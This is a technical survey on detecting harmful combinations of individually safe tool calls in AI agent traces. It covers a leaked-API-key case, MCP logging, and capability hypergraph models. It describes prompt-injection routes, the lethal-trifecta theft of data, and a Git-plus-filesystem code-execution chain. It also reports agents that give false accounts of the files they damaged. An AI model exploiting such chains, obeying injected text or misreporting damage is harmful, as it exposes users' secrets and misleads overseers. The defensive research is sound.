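# Detecting harmful combinations of tools in the tool-call sequences of AI agents

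## Agents, tool calls and the records they leave

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by calling tools, which are outside functions that read files, query databases, run shell commands or send email. The model reads each result before it chooses the next call. A session is one run of the agent on a task, from the request to the last action, and a trace is the ordered record of the session's tool calls. Security analysts search traces for harmful calls and for harmful combinations, which are sets or sequences of calls that cause damage no part of them would cause alone. Many of the methods for finding these combinations come from software and system security. Agents differ from ordinary software in that a language model chooses the order of the calls during the task, rather than a programmer setting it in advance.

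*Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues at Brown University, 2026) reports a small case of this kind. A user asks an agent to set up a new project by copying a configuration file from another project, then to publish the repository on GitHub, a code-hosting site. The configuration file contains a private API key, a secret string that gives access to an account with an outside cloud service. The agent publishes the key along with the other files. Nobody has attacked the agent, and neither the file tool nor the Git tool has malfunctioned.

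The paper describes the leak as a copy followed by a Git command. Spelled out call by call, with invented file names and times, the trace might look like this:

| Time | Tool | Arguments | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02:11 | read_file | path: old-project/.env | two settings and an API key |
| 10:02:14 | write_file | path: new-project/.env; content: the same three lines | file written |
| 10:09:40 | shell | command: git add and git commit | 12 files committed |
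| 10:09:46 | shell | command: git push | branch uploaded to GitHub |

The Brown researchers also ran a harmless version of this session, in which the file only turns on detailed error messages. The two versions can use the same tools in the same order and produce the same success messages, differing only in the text inside the file. A detector that reads only tool names therefore cannot tell them apart.

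The case shows that the leak can happen, but the researchers don't report how often it does. They observed it with Claude 4.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. In the session they recorded for their experiments, they had made the agent aware of what the file contained, and the push still went ahead. So, at least for that model, the leak can't be fully explained by the agent not knowing about the key.

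### The loop, the tools and the protocol

The model never runs a tool itself. As Adam and colleagues lay out the architecture, it produces structured text, commonly in the data format JSON, that names a tool and its arguments. An ordinary deterministic program, the interpreter, parses this text, contacts the server that hosts the tool, appends the server's response to the model's input and runs the model again. The rounds continue until the model returns a final answer to the user. Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *TraceAegis*, a study of anomaly detection in agent traces, write the same loop as a formula:

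a_t = π(h_t, G, T), with h_t = (a_1, o_1, …, a_{t−1}, o_{t−1})

Here a_t is the action at step t, usually a tool call; o is the observation an action returns; h_t is the history so far; G is the objective; T is the set of available tools; and π is the agent's policy, the rule it uses to choose the next action from all of this. Every call can depend on everything before it. In the leaked-key session, the history already includes the key by the time of the push, because read_file returned it seven minutes earlier.

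Agents now reach many tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 to let any compliant agent use any compliant tool server. According to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), developers download MCP's software kits more than 400 million times a month, and Anthropic's own directory lists over 950 servers. Under the current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a server responds to a listing request with the name, plain-language description and input schema of each tool. The schema formally defines the arguments the tool accepts. For example, the schema for the specification's weather tool requires one string, the location. A call contains the tool's name and arguments, and the result contains content and an error flag.

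A schema specifies the form of an argument but not its meaning. The write_file tool in the trace needs a path and some content, both strings, so an API key is valid content. A detector can't rely on the tool's description either. Adam and colleagues point out that descriptions may be outdated, vague or misleading, and the specification requires clients to distrust a tool's behavioural annotations unless they come from a trusted server.

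MCP also keeps servers apart by design. According to the Model Context Protocol's architecture notes, a server should not read the whole conversation or see into other servers. The full history stays with the host, the application that runs the agent. This is sensible for privacy, but when a combination spans two servers, neither can detect it. Finding it requires recording at the host or at some other point through which all the traffic passes.

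The operator has to decide how to group the recorded calls into sessions. The leaked-key case contains two user requests, and the trace above treats them as one session. If an operator started a new trace at every user message, the copy and the push would be in separate records, and neither record would contain the combination. Earlier versions of the protocol provided a rough way to group calls, because a server could issue a session identifier that every later request had to include. The July 2026 revision removed this identifier and the opening handshake, according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026). A server that needs continuity between calls now returns an explicit handle, such as a shopping basket number, and the model passes it back as an ordinary argument.

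The change also helps anyone monitoring the traffic. Handles are visible in the arguments, whereas the old session state was in transport data. According to the release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026), each web request now carries the tool's name in a header, where an intermediary can read it without opening the body. The earlier post on the release candidate (Model Context Protocol, 2026) describes standard labels that let an operator follow a call from the host through the server to whatever the server contacts next. These labels connect calls only if the host attaches them.

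### Permissions, prompt injection and provenance

A permission lets an agent use a tool or access a resource. Many applications pause before each call so the user can approve or refuse it. The MCP specification recommends that a human always be able to deny a call. Adam and colleagues object that users tire of the prompts, and that the method assumes users understand what a shell command will do. In the leaked-key session, the prompt for the last call would read "git push", which the user had just requested. The other common safeguard is a sandbox, which restricts the files and network addresses a program can reach. When the researchers replayed their recorded session inside a sandbox with one fixed policy, the key still leaked because the policy did not depend on the file's contents.

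Prompt injection is text placed in content the agent reads that the agent treats as an instruction. It works because the loop puts tool results into the same input as the user's request, so the model has to infer which text has authority. Liu and colleagues describe tool responses with hidden directives to ignore earlier commands and do something else. They also attribute abnormal behaviour to ordinary tool faults, such as a medical triage tool that sends a patient with a cough to psychiatry, and to user instructions that implicitly require unintended actions. The leaked key fits this last group best. It involves no injected text, so a filter that looks only for that would let the session through.

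Provenance is the record of where a value came from, such as the user's request or an earlier tool's output. In the trace above, an analyst can recover part of the key's provenance by comparing strings, because the content passed to write_file matches what read_file returned. String matching cannot link the write to the push, because Git reads the file from disk and the key does not appear in the arguments of the Git commands. The analyst can infer that link from the paths, since the file is in the folder that Git uploads. If the agent had copied the file with a shell command, the key might not have appeared anywhere in the trace.

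Instructions have provenance, just as data does. Adam and colleagues give the example of a user who tells an agent to read the inbox and carry out the to-do items there. Whoever wrote those emails is then directing an agent that has the user's permissions, and a later step may not show whose instruction the agent is following.

### What a gateway can record

A gateway is a program that sits between the agent and its tool servers, forwards the messages and keeps a copy. Liu and colleagues used Invariant Gateway to collect their benchmark traces, arguing that people who monitor an agent often cannot obtain its prompts or its reasoning. From the gateway's logs they extracted each tool's input, its output and the order of the calls. The table above contains the same information, plus the time of each call.

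Operators may keep less than that. *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, part of OpenTelemetry, a widely used open standard for software monitoring, makes the field for chat history opt-in. That field includes the arguments of past tool calls. Operators have good reason to leave it off, because a log that stores every argument and result also stores every secret that passes through, including the API key. But if a log keeps only tool names and times, the leaked-key session and its harmless counterpart could look identical.

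The model's reasoning does not pass through a gateway, so an analyst who reads the four calls cannot tell whether the model overlooked the key or noticed it and judged that the user wanted it published. Logging code built into the agent's own software can capture plans and rationales where the model exposes them. However, *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 90 core studies, reports that existing approaches record reasoning and permissions much less consistently than inputs, outputs and timing. Some researchers reconstruct the missing reasoning afterwards from the inputs and outputs. Wang and colleagues caution that such a reconstruction is an inference and is less direct evidence than anything the agent itself emitted.

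The gateway also misses side effects inside a tool, because they never cross the boundary it monitors. Adam and colleagues describe a write_file tool that is documented only as writing content to a path, but whose code also sends the tool's name and the content's length to a metrics service. The gateway would log the path, the content and a success message, but not the transmission to the metrics service, which leaves from the tool's own process. Monitoring the operating system captures some of these side effects. Wang and colleagues cite AgentSight, which places probes in the system kernel and at the point where programs encrypt their traffic. These probes require access to the machine running the tool, and many tool servers run on machines that belong to someone else.

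The records still lack links to other sessions. An agent with memory can store an instruction in one session and act on it days later, and Adam and colleagues warn that by then the user who issued it may be hard to identify. The second session's log shows no cause for the action, because the instruction appears only in the first session's log, as a harmless note. Work that passes between agents raises the same problem. Wang and colleagues observe that a log can describe the activity at both ends in detail without recording the connection between them. A gateway for MCP traffic also misses calls to any tool that the developer connected directly to the agent, because those calls don't pass through it.

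### Measures of detection

Later sections report how well various detectors do, and nearly all of the figures derive from four counts. Suppose a detector examines 1,000 sessions, of which 20 are harmful (the numbers are invented):

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 49 | 65 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 931 | 935 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of harmful sessions that the detector flags, here 16 of 20, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless sessions that it flags, here 49 of 980, or 5%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 16 of 65, or about 25%. The false positive rate is a fraction of all harmless sessions, while precision is a fraction of all flagged sessions, so a detector with a low false positive rate can still be wrong about most of the sessions it flags. Precision also depends on how common harm is in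 the test sessions, so a figure from a test set that is half harmful does not apply to a workplace where harm is rare.

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). It is 0.38 in the example, much closer to the lower of the two values than their ordinary average would be. Some studies also report accuracy, the share of all sessions that the detector classifies correctly. Accuracy is 94.7% in the example, but a detector that never flagged anything would reach 98%.

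Many detectors score each session and let the operator choose the threshold above which a session is flagged. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, evaluates the scores without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful session scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. The example has 20 × 980 = 19,600 such pairs, so an AUROC of 0.9 would mean that the harmful session scores higher in 17,640 of them, if there are no ties. An operator still cannot tell from the AUROC how many false alarms a usable threshold would produce.

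## What counts as a harmful combination of safe tools

Counting harmful combinations requires deciding which sessions are harmful and which of those are harmful because of several calls together. Researchers use different criteria for the second decision. *SABER* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, requires only that each action be plausible on its own. By that standard, sequences of plausible actions caused harm at an average rate of 21.0% across the models tested, ranging from 5.7% to 37.6%. *SEAM* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer through its screen, is stricter and requires the instruction and each individual screen to be harmless.

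A definition that an analyst can apply to a trace needs two tests. A set or sequence of calls that ends in harm is a harmful combination if it passes both:

- **Separate acceptability.** Every tool does what its maker intends and documents. A reviewer who saw one call, with its arguments, the request behind it and the rules in force, but not the other calls, would approve it.
- **Removal.** At least two of the calls are necessary to the harm, and leaving out any one of the necessary calls prevents it.

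The leaked API key example passes both tests. A reviewer would approve each call because it served something the user had asked for, and the key would have stayed private if any one of the read, write, commit or push calls had been left out. If the agent had also listed the folder's contents, that call would not belong to the combination, because the leak would have happened without it.

Whether a tool is acceptable on its own depends on the stated rule used to judge it. In *When Safe Skills Collide*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that users install to extend an agent. They sorted what skills can do into eight capabilities, such as reading files or sending data over the network, and defined ten forbidden patterns of capabilities. They counted a skill as individually safe if its own capabilities completed none of these patterns,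 but warn that such a skill may still be vulnerable or malicious. Under a stricter rule that banned all network access, a skill that only sends data would fail by itself, so there would be no combination to look for.

The reviewer needs to see each call's arguments as well as the tool's name. *AGATE* (2026), which presents a runtime defence for agents, notes that reading a file or forwarding a message can be legitimate, and that the order, arguments and authorisation of the operations determine whether together they cross a protected boundary. For example, forwarding a contract to the client who signed it is fine, but forwarding it to a competitor is dangerous regardless of the earlier calls.

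More than one combination can be enough to cause the same harm. Suppose an agent reads an internal document, sends it to an outside mailing list and also posts it on a public page. Removing the email does not prevent the leak, because the post still exposes the document. The session contains two harmful combinations, reading plus emailing and reading plus posting, and each passes the removal test when the other is excluded.

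### Applying the removal test to agents

A language model can act differently each time it runs, so researchers apply the removal test by running a task many times with all the parts present and again with a part missing, then comparing how often harm occurs. Xie, Du and colleagues (2026) did this in *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* with pairs of skills, each made up of a read-only skill that finds things and a skill that acts on what it is given. They counted a run as harmful only if the simulated environment ended in a harmful state, not if the model merely described a risky action. The rate of harmful runs was close to zero with one skill at a time and reached 33.6% with both.

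The result is less clear in another part of the same benchmark, where the agent had to decide whether to approve requests and an earlier skill supplied advisory text, such as a remark that a request appears documented. The rate of risky approvals was 15.7% without the advice and 27.0% with it, so the advice contributes to the harm but is not necessary for it in every run.

In the skills study, the pairs of skills fail the removal test. Wang and colleagues asked agents directly to download a program and run it, which certain pairs of skills appeared to make possible. Claude Haiku 4.5 issued tool calls towards this in all 39 trials, the larger Opus 4.7 stopped after the download, and Sonnet 4.6 refused. The researchers then varied only the installed skills. Compliance was highest, at 17 of 18 trials, with no skills installed. The request and the model's willingness explain those results, and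 the pair of skills was not necessary.

*SEAM* applies the same idea to facts on a screen. Each task has a benign version that differs in one place, so comparing the two isolates the fact that makes the task harmful. Other variants state the harm in one sentence, which helps to distinguish an agent that fails to connect facts across two screens from one that proceeds despite a plain warning.

### Failures that resemble a combination

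A malicious tool is not acceptable on its own, so harm it causes by itself is not a harmful combination of safe tools. *MalTool* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes developers who write harmful behaviour into a tool's code and upload it for others to install. An agent then runs the tool during an ordinary task. One of the 13 behaviours the paper catalogues is searching the user's files for stored passwords and keys. Passing a scan does not prove that a tool is safe. The researchers hid harmful code in 5,727 real tools, and the scanners they tried missed many malicious tools and flagged many harmless ones. An analyst who finds harm in a session that used only approved tools therefore still has to check whether one of them was malicious.

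A single dangerous call fails the removal test because the harm requires only that call. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) examines ordinary requests that lead computer-use agents to do damage. An agent told to change file permissions, without being told whose, may make the files readable by everyone. An agent told to continue in the same file may overwrite the original. Such a session can contain dozens of calls, but one does the damage, and a rule about that call alone would catch it.

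An ordinary bug is a tool failing at its own job, like the faulty medical triage tool mentioned earlier. Repairing the tool ends the harm, whatever other tools the agent has. With a harmful combination, the developers of the individual tools may have nothing to repair.

Finally, a chain can fail at its task without harming anyone. An agent that searches the wrong folder, reads an old report and writes a useless summary wastes time, but nobody loses data, money or control of an account. Task success is a poor guide to harm, since the agent that leaked the key completed its task.

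### Data flows

In a data flow, one call brings private data into the session and a later call sends it outside. In the simplest version, from *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026), a file reader and a web client each pass their own security check, but together they let an agent send an internal document to an outside server. The user may even have asked for the call that sends the data out. In the opening example of *SafetyDrift* (2026), an agent sends a summary to the team through an outside email service, as instructed.

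An outsider who can direct an agent's data flows can use them to steal data. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the three conditions that make this possible: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. Untrusted content is any text or image that an attacker could have supplied. Through prompt injection, the attacker may be able to control how the agent uses the private data and the external channel. An email assistant can meet all three conditions. For example, a stranger could email it, claim to speak for the owner, and ask it to forward the password-reset messages in the inbox.

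Removing any one of the three conditions prevents the theft. According to Willison, vendors have mostly fixed their products this way, usually by closing the outgoing channel. An accidental leak needs only two of the conditions. The API key reached GitHub without any hostile text, so keeping untrusted content away from an agent prevents this kind of theft but not accidental leaks.

Applying the trifecta also requires deciding what counts as one part. Willison describes an MCP server for GitHub as one tool that meets all three conditions, because it could read public issues, which anyone may file, read private repositories, and create pull requests, which are proposed changes to code. Counting by server would find only one part and so no combination, even though the agent has to make separate calls to read the issue, read the private code and open the pull request, each of which is a normal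 use of the server. The call is the better unit, because the harm depends on what the agent did with the server and because a trace is a record of calls. Analysts can also search for such sequences of calls before an agent runs, a method that Thoughtworks' *Toxic flow analysis for AI* (2025) describes as still in its early stages.

### Changes of state

Some combinations destroy data without moving it anywhere outside. Li, He and colleagues (2025), in *STAC*, give an example in which an agent loses the only copy of a patent application:

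| Call | Reason given | Copies left |
|---|---|---|
| Compress the document into a ZIP archive | Saves space | Original and archive |
| Delete the original | It duplicates the archive | Archive |
| Delete all ZIP files | Old downloads that nobody needs | None |

A detector that follows private data to an outside channel would find nothing here. The order of the calls matters too. If the agent had deleted the ZIP files first, then compressed the document and deleted the original, the same three calls would have left one good copy.

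This example shows why the first test limits what the reviewer can see. A reviewer who sees only the last call and the reason for it would treat the deletion as housekeeping, while one who knew the full state of the disk would refuse it, because by then the archive is the only copy. If the reviewer could see the full state, few combinations would pass the test, since the last step of most of them is harmful given the steps before it.

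The removal test can also give the wrong answer when one call supplies the reason for another. Suppose an analyst removes the compression and replays the other two calls exactly as recorded. The document is still lost, because the replay deletes the only copy. But the agent deleted the original because an archive existed. If the analyst removes the compression and lets the agent continue from that point, the agent no longer has that reason, and the document would probably survive. In such cases, the analyst has to rerun the session instead of replaying the recorded calls.

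Li and colleagues wrote the example as an attack in which a user who wants to destroy the document asks for each step, and they label the last step malicious. A forgetful user could make the same requests over an afternoon, and the tool calls would be identical. The definition leaves out intent because, although intent can decide whether anyone is to blame, the document is lost either way.

### Joined capabilities

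Two tools can also permit something that neither permits alone. For example, the security firm Cyata found three flaws in Anthropic's official MCP server for Git, the version-control program, and disclosed them in January 2026, after Anthropic had released fixes. Cyata's *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server* reports that an attacker could exploit the flaws through prompt injection and, if a filesystem server was also enabled, run code on the user's machine.

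Git reads settings from files, and some of these settings can make it run other programs. The filesystem server could write files but not run them. When the Git server was also enabled, an agent could write settings through the filesystem server that Git would act on when the Git server ran it, even though the Git server was not meant for writing arbitrary settings. This combination was common because the coding editors in which people used the Git server usually let the agent write files, either through a filesystem server or through the editor itself.

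The Git server, however, had bugs of its own. Each of the three has an entry in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws:

- INCIBE's *CVE-2025-68143* (2025), published by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, records that the server's tool for creating repositories accepted any location on the disk.
- GitLab's *CVE-2025-68145* (2025) records that an operator could restrict the server to one repository, but that the server did not check later calls against the restriction.
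- CVE-2025-68144 concerns an argument that the server passed to Git without checking it.

Cyata found that an attacker could delete files and load private files into the model's input using only the Git server, so those harms count as ordinary bugs. Running code required a second tool, so that attack passes the removal test. It fails separate acceptability because the Git server did not stay within its intended limits. It is therefore a mixed case, in which the harm depended on both a defect in one tool and the use of another.

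The maintainers fixed the Git server by removing its repository-creating tool in version 2025.9.25 and adding the missing path check in version 2025.12.18. Cyata still advises operators to audit which MCP servers run together. Tools can also be harmful in combination when each works as designed. For example, an agent with one tool that requests a password reset and another that reads the inbox where the reset code arrives could take over the account.

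The official record of the Git flaws gives little sign that they could be combined with a filesystem server. INCIBE rates CVE-2025-68143 as medium, at 6.5 on the standard ten-point severity scale, and describes only what the Git server did. Anyone who used that score to decide how urgently to update would have had to work out the added risk from the combination themselves. The reviewers of Cyata's first report, in June 2025, also saw only the Git server's problems, and they classed the report as informative a day later. Anthropic reopened it after a second report in July demonstrated code execution. The second report also contained a new bug, so the combination may not have been the only reason for reopening it.

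### Who could have anticipated the harm

Xie and colleagues call an agent's security an "emergent property" of the paths it takes through its skills. Here, "emergent" means that the whole has a property that none of the parts has. Such a property can still be worked out, as when Cyata's researchers derived the danger from how Git uses its settings and what the two servers could do.

Whether a combination is unanticipated depends on which person's or system's knowledge is considered. The maker of a filesystem server can test it thoroughly without knowing which other servers a user will install beside it. Willison criticises MCP because it encourages users to mix tools from different sources, which leaves no vendor in a position to protect them.

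The deployer, who chooses the set of tools, is better placed to foresee harmful combinations but has many to check. Wang and colleagues had 651 skills that each passed their policy individually, and these form 211,575 pairs, not counting groups of three. Their scanner flagged 22.25% of the pairs. After a human audit of a sample, the researchers estimated that only 18.2% of the scanner's pattern matches were real risks. Most of the risks a deployer could predict from a list of capabilities would therefore be false alarms.

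The agent has information that the others lack, because its input contains the session history. It may still fail to act on that information, as in the leaked-key session. *SEAM* likewise argues that computer-use agents can know of harm that arises across screens and commit it anyway. Agents also often fail to react after the damage is done. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 207 reported incidents and exploits in which agents damaged or exposed files. Among the reports that describe the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68%, recognised the harm in 21%, and gave a false account of events in 11%. The reports include single destructive commands as well as combinations, so these percentages cover reactions to damage in general.

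Whether anyone foresaw a combination would be a poor third test. If a harmful combination had to be unanticipated, the Git case would have stopped counting as one for Anthropic in July 2025, when Cyata reported it, but would still have counted for users who had not heard of it. The danger to an unpatched machine was the same before and after the report. Foresight does affect detection, because an analyst can write a rule only for a combination that somebody has already thought of.

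Detection also depends on whether there is an attacker. An attacker can pick a rare combination and keep trying until the agent completes it, whereas accidents arise from ordinary user requests. Code execution through the Git and filesystem servers is unlikely to happen by chance because someone has to write the settings for that purpose, but leaks and lost documents can happen without anyone intending them. A prompt injection attack leaves hostile text in something the agent read, and an analyst with a full log can look for it. After an accident, the only evidence may be the calls and the data that passed between them.

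## Why tools that pass separate checks can fail together

Security reviewers usually approve tools and skills one at a time, but a collection of approved parts can still be unacceptable. This can be shown with a simple mathematical model called the capability hypergraph, which was introduced in a March 2026 paper and developed in *Capability Safety as Datalog* (Spera, 2026) later that month. An analyst can use the model to record what each tool contributes and calculate what the tools permit together.

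### Capability hypergraphs and closure

A capability is something an agent can do or obtain, such as reading private data. Spera represents capabilities as points in a hypergraph, a graph in which an arrow can start from several points at once instead of only one. Each arrow is a rule (S, T), meaning that an agent with every capability in S also gains every capability in T. If the agent lacks even one capability in S, the rule has no effect.

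Take three capabilities, "read private data", "send outside" and "leak", and one rule:

{read private data, send outside} → {leak}

The closure of a set A, written cl(A), is everything an agent can reach if it starts with A. Formally, it is the smallest set that contains A and, for every rule (S, T), contains T whenever it contains all of S. To compute it, the analyst starts with A and repeatedly adds the results of each rule whose preconditions are all present, until nothing new appears. The analyst also chooses a set F of forbidden capabilities, which here contains only the leak. A set is safe if its closure contains no member of F.

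| Starting set | Does the rule fire? | Closure | Safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| {read private data} | No, "send outside" is missing | {read private data} | Yes |
| {send outside} | No, "read private data" is missing | {send outside} | Yes |
| {read private data, send outside} | Yes | {read private data, send outside, leak} | No |

The table proves Spera's central theorem that safe sets are not closed under union, which means two sets can each be safe while their union is unsafe. One counterexample is enough to disprove the universal claim that combining safe sets always produces a safe set. The theorem does not show how often approved tools fail together, only that checking tools separately, however carefully, cannot guarantee that they are safe in combination.

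The failure depends on the rule having two preconditions. If every rule had only one, an analyst could trace each reachable capability back to a single starting capability. That capability would belong to one of the two original sets, so reviewing that set alone would have exposed the danger.

Checking pairs of tools instead of single tools helps only with rules that have two preconditions. Suppose the forbidden outcome is theft by an outsider, and it requires all three conditions of Willison's lethal trifecta: private data, untrusted content and an outside channel. Every pair is then safe, but all three together are unsafe. *Unsafe Only in Combination* (2026) turns existing security benchmarks into matched variants to estimate how far the risk of the three together exceeds the sum of the risks from the separate parts.

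### Minimal unsafe sets and what they cost to find

A minimal unsafe set is an unsafe set that becomes safe if any one member is removed. In the example, {read private data, send outside} is the only such set made up of capabilities that tools would supply. The set {leak} also meets the definition, but trivially, because its only member is the forbidden outcome. Adding a calculator to {read private data, send outside} would produce a set that is unsafe but not minimal, because it would still be unsafe without the calculator. This definition applies the removal test for harmful combinations to capabilities instead of calls.

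Minimal unsafe sets of tools depend on which outcome the analyst forbids. If the forbidden outcome is any data leak, one tool that reads data and another that sends it are enough, whereas data theft through prompt injection requires three tools.

An agent's capabilities are safe exactly when they include none of the minimal unsafe sets. An operator could therefore compute a complete list of these sets once and consult it whenever somebody installs a tool.

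Spera gives two results on how much computation these calculations take. The first is that computing a closure takes on the order of n + mk steps, where n is the number of capabilities, m is the number of rules and k is the largest number of preconditions in any rule. This is linear in the size of the rules. The program keeps a count of each rule's missing preconditions and lowers it each time the agent gains one of them. When the count reaches zero, the rule fires. Each count drops at most k times, which accounts for the mk term.

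The second result is that deciding whether a set is a minimal unsafe set is coNP-complete. There is no known fast method for solving coNP-complete problems, and most computer scientists expect that none exists.

This second claim appears to be wrong, because the definition supplies a fast method. The analyst computes the closure of the set and confirms that it contains something forbidden, then leaves out each member in turn, recomputes the closure and confirms that the forbidden capability is gone. Leaving out one member at a time is enough, because in this model removing more members never adds a capability. A set with b members therefore needs b + 1 closures, each computed in linear time, so the set of "read private data" and "send outside" needs three. If the problem were also coNP-complete, P would equal NP, which most computer scientists believe is false. Spera's proof starts from the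 problem of recognising a minimal transversal, a set that shares a member with every group in a list and would stop doing so if any member were removed, but the same member-by-member check solves that problem quickly too.

Listing every minimal unsafe set can take a lot of computation. If a harm requires 20 steps and the agent has two interchangeable tools for each, every choice of one tool per step is a minimal unsafe set, so there are 2^20, or 1,048,576, of them. Realistic chains are likely to be shorter. With three steps and five tools for each, there are 125 such sets, which a computer can list easily. Computing time is therefore a weaker objection to the method than the coNP claim suggests.

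### How much of this is new

The mathematics is old. Spera's second paper shows that capability hypergraphs are equivalent to propositional Datalog, a simple rule language from database research. In Datalog, the example would be the rule "if the agent can read private data and can send outside, then it can leak". Spera calls the link between such rules and hypergraphs classical and concedes that an ordinary graph can express a joint condition if the analyst adds an artificial point for "both present". The theorem follows from any system of rules with joint conditions, and the hypergraph is a convenient notation for them.

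The equivalence has practical uses, however. Database researchers have methods for updating the consequences of a set of rules when one rule changes, without recomputing everything. An operator who adds a tool server could use these methods. The rules applied during the check also form a record of why a set of tools is unsafe, which a reviewer can check step by step.

A more serious limitation is that closure ignores the order of calls. The three calls that destroyed the patent application would have left a copy intact if made in another order, but the capabilities, and so the closure, are the same in both orders. Closure also ignores the text inside a file, so it cannot distinguish the leaked-key session from its harmless counterpart.

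In *Runaway Reaction*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) account for the order in which capabilities are used. They define a skill's capability space as all the sequences of one or more of its capabilities, with none repeated. If one skill can read and summarise and another can send, the first has four sequences (read; summarise; read then summarise; summarise then read) and the second has one. Together, their three capabilities form 15 sequences, and 10 of these, including "read, summarise, send", are possible only when the skills are combined.

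Their first theorem is that if every arrangement in the combined space is safe, each skill is safe by itself, but skills that are safe by themselves may be unsafe together. Their second is that when both skills are safe separately, the combination is unsafe exactly when at least one of the arrangements added by combining them is unsafe. They therefore conclude that a reviewer who examines only each skill's own space cannot observe the unsafe arrangement.

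These theorems follow almost directly from the definitions, since the additional arrangements are defined as the ones that neither skill has alone. They agree with Spera's theorem and extend it to cases where order matters. But Zhou and colleagues take the set of safe arrangements as given, whereas Spera's rules let an analyst derive an unsafe outcome from simpler facts. The number of arrangements also grows very quickly with the number of capabilities. Ten capabilities have 9,864,100 arrangements, too many to label by hand. The conclusion about reviewers applies only to a reviewer who considers a skill in complete isolation. A reviewer who asks what the skill could do alongside a file reader is already examining a combination.

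Both models assume that adding a capability never removes another. If an operator adds a tool that strips secrets from outgoing files, the models still classify an unsafe set of tools as unsafe, because the agent could send a file without using the new tool. This is correct about what the agent could do, but it may not reliably predict what the agent will do.

### Older results in access control

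The same problem arises in operating systems. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) models permissions as a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each object, such as a file, and a list of rights in each cell. Commands change the table, and a command can require several rights at once. In one example, a command gives a program temporary permission to read a file only if the program has an "indirect read" right over a second program and the second program has the right to read the file.

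Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved in 1976 that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every system, whether some sequence of commands could put a particular right into a cell of the access table that did not have it before. In their model, commands can create new users and objects, so the table can grow without limit. Spera's closure computation always finishes because the list of capabilities is finite and fixed in advance. An agent that can create accounts, install skills or start other agents is closer to the 1976 model, so describing it with a fixed list is a simplification.

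Harrison and colleagues stressed that an analyst might still be able to decide the question for a particular system despite this result. They also gave an algorithm for systems in which each command performs only one operation, though they thought such systems unrealistic. Tripunitara and Li later found two errors in the paper, which they describe in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*. One was in the proof about single-operation systems, which assumed that an analyst could ignore commands that delete rights or objects. Tripunitara and Li repaired the proof, and the general impossibility result stands. The error is relevant to capability models because they also leave out deletion. *Safety Analysis in the NGAC Model* (Tan, Davies and colleagues, 2025) shows that the safety problem for NGAC, a more recent access-control model, is coNP-complete under mild assumptions,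 and gives an algorithm that is much faster than trying every possibility.

*The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) makes permission depend on what a person has already seen. Its example is an analyst at a financial firm that advises competing companies. After opening Oil Company A's files, the analyst may still open a bank's, because the bank is not a competitor, but may not open Oil Company B's. If the analyst had opened Oil Company B's files first, Oil Company A's would be off limits instead. Either oil company's files are acceptable alone, but seeing both creates a conflict of interest.

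A closure calculation would classify anyone with access to both oil companies' data as unsafe from the start. The Chinese Wall policy lets the analyst use either company's data first and blocks access to the other's only after that. The same approach works for tool-call traces. Almost any useful office agent can read private files and send messages, so an alarm based on which tools an agent has would go off constantly. A rule based on history is triggered only when an agent that has read something private tries to send a message.

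Brewer and Nash also noticed that two people can break the policy together while each obeys the basic access rule. For example, one person has access to Oil Company A and a bank, and the other has access to Oil Company B and the same bank. If the first copies Oil Company A's information into the bank's files, the second can read it there. Brewer and Nash therefore added a second rule, which blocks a write if the person can read another company's confidential data, unless someone has disguised that data so that nobody can identify the company. Two agents that share a folder could leak information in the same way.

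The history has to follow the right person or program. Brewer and Nash warned against keeping a separate history for each pair of user and process, because a user could then open files from competing companies by using two programs. An operator who starts a new trace at every user message creates a similar gap.

*ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to the data that an agent handles. Each value carries a list of the places where it may go, and a value made from several others may go only where all of them could. If a contract may go only to internal email, and a price list may go to internal email or the public website, then a summary of both may go only to internal email. Rewriting the summary cannot add permissions. *ChainCaps* limits its claims to data movements that a proxy between the agent and its tools can observe, and it assumes that the tools' declared permissions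 are trustworthy. In the leaked-key session, such a proxy would probably not detect Git reading the key from the disk.

### Measured rates for separate and combined skills

A closure shows what is possible, and how often agents do it is a matter for experiment. Xie and colleagues divide the risk of a path through several skills into two factors:

r = a × q

Here a is the probability that the agent takes the path, and q is the probability that the path ends in harm if the agent takes it. A language model's tendencies affect both probabilities, and neither appears in a capability hypergraph.

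Their benchmark, SCR-Bench, has three parts. The first, which tests the flow of capabilities, contains 150 cases, each pairing a skill that finds things with a skill that acts. The cases cover areas such as access permissions, device control and scheduled tasks. The researchers ran nine models under five conditions: a control, the finding skill alone, the acting skill alone, both skills with neutral instructions, and both with instructions that spelled out the chain. They repeated each case five times, which gives 750 runs per model and condition. The rate of harmful runs was 0% for every model in the control and with the finding skill alone. The other rates varied widely:

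| Model | Acting skill alone | Both skills, neutral instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 4.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 1.3% | 25.5% |
| GLM-5 | 0.7% | 26.4% |
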